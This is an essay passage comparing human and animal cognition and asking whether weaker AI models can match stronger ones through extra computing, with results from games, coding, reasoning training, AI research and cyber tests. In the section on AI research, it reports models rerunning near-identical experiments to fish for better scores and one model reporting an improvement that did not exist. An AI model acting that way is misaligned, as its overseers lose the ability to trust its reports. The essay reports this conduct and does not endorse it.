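Bostrom uses hunter-gatherers to argue that human achievements come to a substantial degree from this inborn difference, a better brain architecture, rather than from belonging to a giant collective intelligence. Members of a small, isolated band can do many things that no other animal can, even though they don't belong to a large modern society.

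Grace replied in *Superintelligence 5* that an isolated band of humans is part of a much larger group than it seems, because earlier generations passed down their knowledge through language. If humans were merely very good at accumulating knowledge, we would expect isolated bands to be about as capable as they are. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that this makes the evidence hard to interpret.

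Henrich often tells a story that supports Grace. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began making their own. They ate plenty but grew weaker and died. Henrich thinks they left out preparation steps that make the plant safe. Nobody supposes they had worse brains than the Yandruwandha. They had the same built-in design, but without the local knowledge it wasn't enough to keep them alive.

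Even so, Bostrom is right that the size of the living population can't be the main difference, since a band of a few dozen hunter-gatherers can do things that thousands of chimpanzees can't. Grace's reply doesn't explain why the band's ancestors could accumulate and pass on so much knowledge when the chimpanzees' ancestors couldn't. The comparison shows that humans have some inborn advantage, but it doesn't show what that advantage is.

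### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that humans' advantage over other apes is a new kind of thinking, not just more of the same kind. Many animals notice that two things look alike, but Penn and his colleagues claim that only humans can compare one relation with another, as when we see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. They think analogy, grammar and an understanding of hidden causes all depend on this ability.

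In a simpler version of the test, an animal sees two identical shapes and then has to choose another pair of identical shapes over a pair that differ. Most animals find this hard, but chimpanzees can do it after learning plastic tokens that stand for "same" and "different". Children under four succeed only when someone gives them words for the relation. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, crows have also managed tasks of this kind.

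Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli weren't convinced by such successes, because an animal might notice only that both pairs have little variety, without considering how the shapes in each pair are related. The objection is fair for pairs of shapes, but it would be easier to accept if they could name a short task that no animal could solve in a similar way.

The tokens fit the reduction claim rather well. A token turns a relation between two things into a single thing, which frees up working memory, and a trainer can teach its use. But the chimpanzees got their tokens from humans, and no one has seen a chimpanzee invent one.

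### Squares, baboons and crows

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has a more precise proposal, that humans have a mental language made of simple symbols and a rule for combining them. His lecture slides (Dehaene, 2024) list a few basic ideas of number and geometry and one operation, repetition, which can apply to its own results. For example, a zigzag path around eight points becomes a short instruction to repeat a smaller repeated movement, starting one point further on each time. The length of the shortest such instruction should predict how difficult a pattern is for people. Dehaene reports that the same language also predicts the difficulty of sequences built from two sounds.

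In this language, a square has a short description: draw a side, turn a right angle and repeat. An irregular four-sided shape has a long one because every side and angle is different. Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues tested whether this difference in length matters in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*. On each trial, people saw six four-sided shapes and looked for the one that didn't match. The odd one out always had one corner moved by the same distance, so the difference on the screen was equally large for every shape.

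People, including French kindergartners and Himba adults in Africa who had not been to school, found the odd one out much more easily among squares and rectangles than among irregular shapes. After more than 8,000 trials, baboons were still wrong about half the time, whatever the shape (Collège de France, 2021). Guessing among six shapes would have made them wrong five times out of six, so they had understood the task, but right angles and parallel sides did not help them. A neural network that recognises objects predicted the baboons' errors. To predict the humans' errors, the researchers had to add symbolic information, such as how many right angles each shape had.

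This was strong evidence for a difference in design. Kindergartners have small working memories, and the Himba adults had never studied geometry, so neither memory nor schooling easily explained the result.

Four years later, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder gave carrion crows a similar test in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025). They first taught the birds to peck the odd one out among unrelated shapes, then switched to four-sided ones. The crows did better with more regular shapes from the start. Nieder told ScienceAlert that the crows, like humans, had most trouble with the rhombus. NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) quotes Sablé-Meyer as saying that baboons are much more closely related to us than crows are and had far more training.

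There were only two crows, and birds may have evolved a sensitivity to symmetry for reasons that don't apply to humans. The crows may have used a visual shortcut while the humans used symbols, but if a shortcut can produce the same pattern of successes and errors, that pattern is not good evidence that humans use symbols. At the least, a preference for regular shapes no longer separates humans from all other animals.

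Studies of nested patterns also suggest something more like a difference of degree than a rule that only the human brain can use. Researchers taught people and animals sequences of symbols that fit both a nested rule and a simple order. American adults, American children and Indigenous Amazonian adults all tended to choose the nested rule, though the children's choices also depended on their working memory. Macaques chose it only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as macaques.

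### Which observations would separate the explanations

If capacity is the main difference, apes should succeed at short enough versions of typically human tasks, and people whose memory is busy should make ape-like mistakes. There is some evidence for both. Apes pass the tests of matching relations once they have tokens, and Cantlon and Piantadosi note that adults solving analogies tend to match objects instead of relations when they also have something to remember. A short task that apes could not learn with any amount of training or any tokens would count against capacity and in favour of a new design. The geometry test was the best candidate for such a task, and the baboons' failure on it remains a problem for the capacity theory.

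The most direct test would add neurons to an ape without changing anything else. As a first step, a German and Japanese team gave marmosets, which are small monkeys, a gene found only in humans. The team reported in 2020 that the gene had enlarged the neocortex of the marmoset fetuses. The team ended the pregnancies for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been cleverer.

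Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a partial test of the knowledge explanation. A full test would require raising children with no inherited knowledge, which would be unethical. From the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought together many deaf children who had no shared sign language. Within about a decade they had created one with its own grammar, and younger pupils developed it further. The children had grown up among people who talked and gestured, so they weren't starting from nothing. But no one had taught them the grammar, and no group of apes has done anything similar, even after learning signs from humans, so inherited knowledge can't be the whole difference.

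The explanations may also work together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the possibility that every human mental ability exists in some other animal and that only the combination is unique to humans. A larger memory would then be useful partly because the same animal could also learn from others and make things with its hands.

### Whether a small change could produce a sharp threshold

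Cantlon and Piantadosi's account depends on small gains in capacity making large differences in ability, and they use a simple example to argue that this can happen. A learner who can remember only AB or ABA can't see that ABAB is a repeated pair. With room for a fourth item, the learner can see the pattern and continue it indefinitely. They also programmed an ideal learner that looks for the shortest rule behind a sequence. For very short sequences there was usually no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so the learner could only memorise. Rules became worth finding once it could hold more than about four or five items.

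They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. With slightly faster growth, it can recognise new kinds of pattern. This jump is real but is little help in understanding apes, because log(log(n)) is only about 4.3 in base 2 for an input of a million symbols, and the theorem concerns how memory grows with the input, whereas an animal's memory is roughly fixed.

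A threshold in how accurately knowledge is passed on seems a more promising explanation. Suppose that making a certain tool takes ten steps and that every expert has two pupils. If pupils copy each step correctly 92 per cent of the time, they have a 43 per cent chance of getting all ten right, so each expert leaves 0.87 new experts on average. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 60 per cent and each expert leaves 1.2. After twenty generations, a hundred experts have become about six at 92 per cent accuracy and about 3,700 at 95 per cent. Both groups could keep a tool that takes five steps. A modest improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a species keeps a few simple traditions, as chimpanzees do, or goes on adding to them, as humans do.

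In the example, an improvement of three percentage points in copying makes the difference between losing the tool and spreading it. That improvement could come from a larger memory or from an inborn habit of watching others. Only the habit would be built-in design, and even then it need not resemble the deep difference in quality that the rocket suggests.

This also affects what we can infer about minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky considers the argument that humans gained so much over chimpanzees because they crossed a threshold in sharing knowledge that can be crossed only once, so an AI with a better brain than ours might gain much less over us. He answers that we may be only just over the threshold, since we can't copy skills between brains as computers copy files. Bostrom similarly thinks we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization",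 because we filled that niche by getting there first. If so, much smarter minds would be possible, but the next improvement wouldn't necessarily matter as much as the one that separated us from chimpanzees.

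## Whether weaker AI models can match stronger ones with more computing

Researchers can run the exchange test directly on AI models because, with enough money, they can give a language model a thousand times as much computing, whereas they have no way to add neurons to an ape.

### What extra computing can buy

A company can use computing to train a larger model or to train a model for longer. It can also run a finished model for longer on each question, or have it attempt each question many times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, gives the computing needed for training as roughly κ × N × D, where N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, D is how many words or parts of words it is trained on, and κ is a constant, usually about 6.

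Training a model with 500 billion adjustable numbers on 10 trillion words takes about 3 × 10^25 steps. If the finished model uses a trillion steps per word, the same amount of computing could produce 30 billion answers of a thousand words each. The company pays for training once, but it pays for long thinking and repeated attempts on every question.

Training a larger model is less useful for the exchange test, because it replaces the weaker model instead of helping it. The new model has more memory, has probably learned more, and may have a different design. Longer thinking and extra attempts leave the weaker model unchanged. Longer thinking acts like extra speed, since each step can build on the one before. Extra attempts act like extra processors, since they can run at the same time but don't use each other's results.

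### An exchange rate for Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computing during play it takes to make up for less training in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having them play against themselves on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Before each move, a program searched possible continuations, and Jones could choose how many positions it examined.

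On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search. Jones tried searches of up to 512 positions, so in some cases the weaker program could catch up using a search that anyone with a graphics card could run. But each program's strength levelled off as its search grew, so search couldn't make up for every shortage of training.

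Jones also found that a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The same would happen if the players drew random numbers and the highest number won. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex may work similarly, with each program in effect having a pool of strategies in proportion to its computing, but accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

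The programs improved smoothly. Jones had wondered whether they would show sudden jumps in skill, which might have meant that they had found some key insight. Jones warns that the smooth improvement could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. All the programs also learned in the same way, so the experiment compares different amounts of training and search within one design.

### What 250 attempts can do

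In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. The weaker model therefore overtook the stronger one with more attempts, although the stronger one would presumably also have done better with 250.

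The result also shows that some bugs were much harder for the model than others. If it had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given bug on each attempt, 250 independent attempts would have fixed practically all of them. It failed on 44 per cent, so its chance per attempt on most of those was probably below 1 per cent, and on some it may have been zero.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers estimate it by running more than k attempts and counting the successes. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include neither right one. The other 196 include at least one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 196/252, or 78 per cent, while pass@1 is 20 per cent. For a set of problems, researchers average the estimates.

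Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, comes closer at large k to measuring what the model can do at all, which is what people usually mean by the quality of an intelligence.

### Did training models to reason extend their reach?

Models trained to reason do much better on mathematics and programming than the base models they come from, which have only learned to predict text. Usually, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. This practice might lead a model to discover new ways of thinking.

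Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reasoning-trained versions, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of practice problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

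An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. After training, it has an 80 per cent chance on 50 of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 4 and the trained model about 40. With 20 attempts, both solve about 50, and with 100, the base model solves about 80 and the trained model still solves 50. Training has made the model far more reliable on the problems it can still solve, but the model no longer produces some of the unusual approaches that occasionally worked.

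A base model might also reach the right number by luck, since many mathematics problems have short answers. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On problems from a harder competition, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible.

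If Yue and colleagues are right, the gap between the models was one of efficiency, though it looked like one of quality. A few hundred attempts are practical to run, so this gap passes the exchange test and supports the reduction claim in practice. The trained model was better at selecting what to try first, which is a method.

Two replies appeared within months. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, though, training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, or even narrowed it, as Yue and colleagues had reported. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that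 too many of the base models' successes were lucky. They counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and the trained model then stayed ahead even when both models had many attempts. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, while Yue and colleagues had read it themselves but for far fewer problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary reasoning training often fails to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of the base model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then lets it practise. In three families of models, this raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). Yue and colleagues had similarly found that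 a model trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

So the clearest way to extend what a model can do is to have something more capable teach it. The reduction claim predicts this, if this sort of training counts as teaching, which is borderline. The Nvidia result is more interesting for someone who believes in a separate quality, because no teacher supplied the solutions. But people also acquire most of their methods through practice, and a model that has found a new method can then pass it on.

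### The need to recognise a right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which one. With software, a program can run the tests and discard the attempts that fail. Brown and colleagues point out that extra attempts translate directly into better results only where a computer can check the answers.

Without a way to check answers, the obvious method is to take the most common one from many attempts. This works if the right answer is the most common. But if a model gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, 100 attempts will almost certainly include the right answer at least once, yet the most common answer will almost certainly be the wrong one. Another thousand attempts would make that outcome even more likely.

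An imperfect checker also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. In a thousand attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random from these has about a 9 per cent chance of being right. A million attempts would give the same 9 per cent, so raising it would require a better checker.

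This limits what we can learn about the quality of intelligence from giving weak models more attempts. When a weak model catches up because a program checks its work, the program supplies a sense of which ideas are good, which the stronger model may have had by itself. Nobody has such a program for most of Bostrom's hard cases, such as novels and new scientific theories.

### Asking models to invent a training method

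Research on AI falls somewhere in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each measurement is expensive and depends partly on luck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

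GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous measure that ignored how much it slowed training. The model seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the model's own report.

Both models spent some of their budget rerunning almost identical experiments and reporting the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because the measurement was noisy, the extra attempts produced results that looked better but weren't. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of twenty runs will on average be nearly two points too high.

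Newer models with later training data had evidently learned about the human method, and they did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also ran something close to a teaching test by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper describing the method, but the model still fell short of the paper's score. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

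A paper may leave out a lot that its authors know, though, such as which settings matter and which early failures to ignore. The comparison was also unequal, because Epoch AI picked a published method that worked from everything that many researchers had tried that year, while the models had one project each. A typical human team with the same budget might also have got 15 per cent or nothing. A fairer exchange test would give the models hundreds of separate projects and keep the best result after checking it properly, then repeat this with ten times the budget to see whether the results improved.

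*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. According to the post, agents make progress on AI research where success is easy to verify, but real research is much more open-ended.

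### From no successes to nothing but successes

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much sharper gap between models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers for the two newer models.

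| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Ordinary resources can close some gaps between models. The earlier Astra, for example, gets the same result as the later one if it has nearly three times as long and about two and a half times as much money.

There is only limited evidence that the difference between them and GPT-5.6 Sol is of another kind, because the published summaries don't give Sol's budget or number of attempts. Even if Sol had failed ten times in a row, its true chance of success could plausibly have been as high as 26 per cent, and at that rate ten more attempts would probably have produced a success. Other tests suggest that Sol is less reliable rather than incapable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models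 for security risks, reports that Sol succeeded on 17 per cent of a set of hard tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 39 per cent. Neither succeeded on any task in the hardest group.

Even those figures are ambiguous in the same way as success rates in groups of people. If Sol has a 17 per cent chance on every hard task, three attempts would give it a 43 per cent chance, slightly better than the newer model's single attempt. But if it always fails on the same tasks, more attempts would not raise its success rate.

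The institute tested the models with their safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company. The test conditions matter less for comparing the three models, as long as all of them had the same advantages.

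Long tasks exaggerate small differences between models, so a jump from never finishing a task to always finishing it needn't mean that the newer models have something entirely new. If a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it finishes about 3 times in 100. At 99 per cent, it finishes 72 times in 100. The weaker model would need about 37 attempts to have the same chance of finishing at least once, which would be affordable at a few hundred dollars per attempt.

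An earlier test by the AI Security Institute had 32 steps, and the institute plotted each model's progress against the amount of text it had processed, up to 100 million words or parts of words. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole task in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The models were allowed comparable amounts of text, so Mythos wasn't ahead merely because it had processed more. It may have known more about computer security or had better methods for searching a network, and the results don't separate these advantages from those of a better design.

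Results on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, are similar. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10 per cent on them in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 later scored about 75 per cent. Epoch AI ran both at maximum reasoning effort. They may still have used different amounts of computing, because a model can end its reasoning early, and a weaker model may do so before it has solved the problem. But extra reasoning time doesn't help a model that has run out of things to try, just as Birch gained little from its thousandth hour.

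### Proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics should be the best field for turning computing into discoveries because it has a perfect checker. A computer can accept or reject any proof written in the language Lean. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that since May 2026, AI has disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and settled hundreds of other open questions. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came in November, as did the most famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis.

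The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a simple estimate. According to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the help of Claude, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

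Blind search could not have found this proof in practice. Even with two plausible choices for each line, there would be about 10^5,100,000 possible proofs. Something must have guided Claude to a tiny fraction of them. Whether the reduction claim holds here depends on whether that was knowledge and method or something further.

Mathematicians have answered this for some earlier results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, wrote huge numbers of small programs, scored them automatically and made new ones from the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Much of the credit goes to search. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had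 found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. The model had discovered nothing new, but its breadth of knowledge was useful because no single mathematician could have read so much.

New ideas from AI are usually compared to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be the equivalent for mathematics. Commentators first took Move 37 for a mistake and later admired it as original. AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about one in 10,000. If that is right, a crowd of 10,000 strong players would probably have included someone who suggested the move, but the others would probably have talked them out of it. AlphaGo was better at recognizing that the move was good, an ability it had learned from millions of games.

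It is too early to say whether the same is true of the Riemann proof, because hardly anyone can read it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the figure was about 60,000. He also wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Until someone identifies the necessary part, nobody can say how much of the work was search, how much was combining known results, or whether it contains a new idea.

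De Toffoli and Duede argue that something people can't understand isn't really a proof, because a proof should give insight that mathematicians can share. That may be a good account of what mathematicians want, but it doesn't change the comparison between minds much, since people now know that the hypothesis is true and didn't before. Similarly, the imaginary person who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning on paper ended up with a correct theory that meant nothing to them.

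The proof's length is at least a familiar kind of problem. Someone reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish all 60,000 pages. A hundred mathematicians could divide it up and finish in two months, but any of them would still find it hard to hold the whole argument in mind. A shorter version might make that easier, if one exists.

There is some reason to think that one exists. Landymore mentions another mathematician who had been working on the hypothesis for more than ten years and released a proof early because of Anthropic's announcement. The proof is less than 1,000 pages long. If it holds up, the difference between Claude and at least one person on the most famous problem in mathematics was how long they took to solve it.
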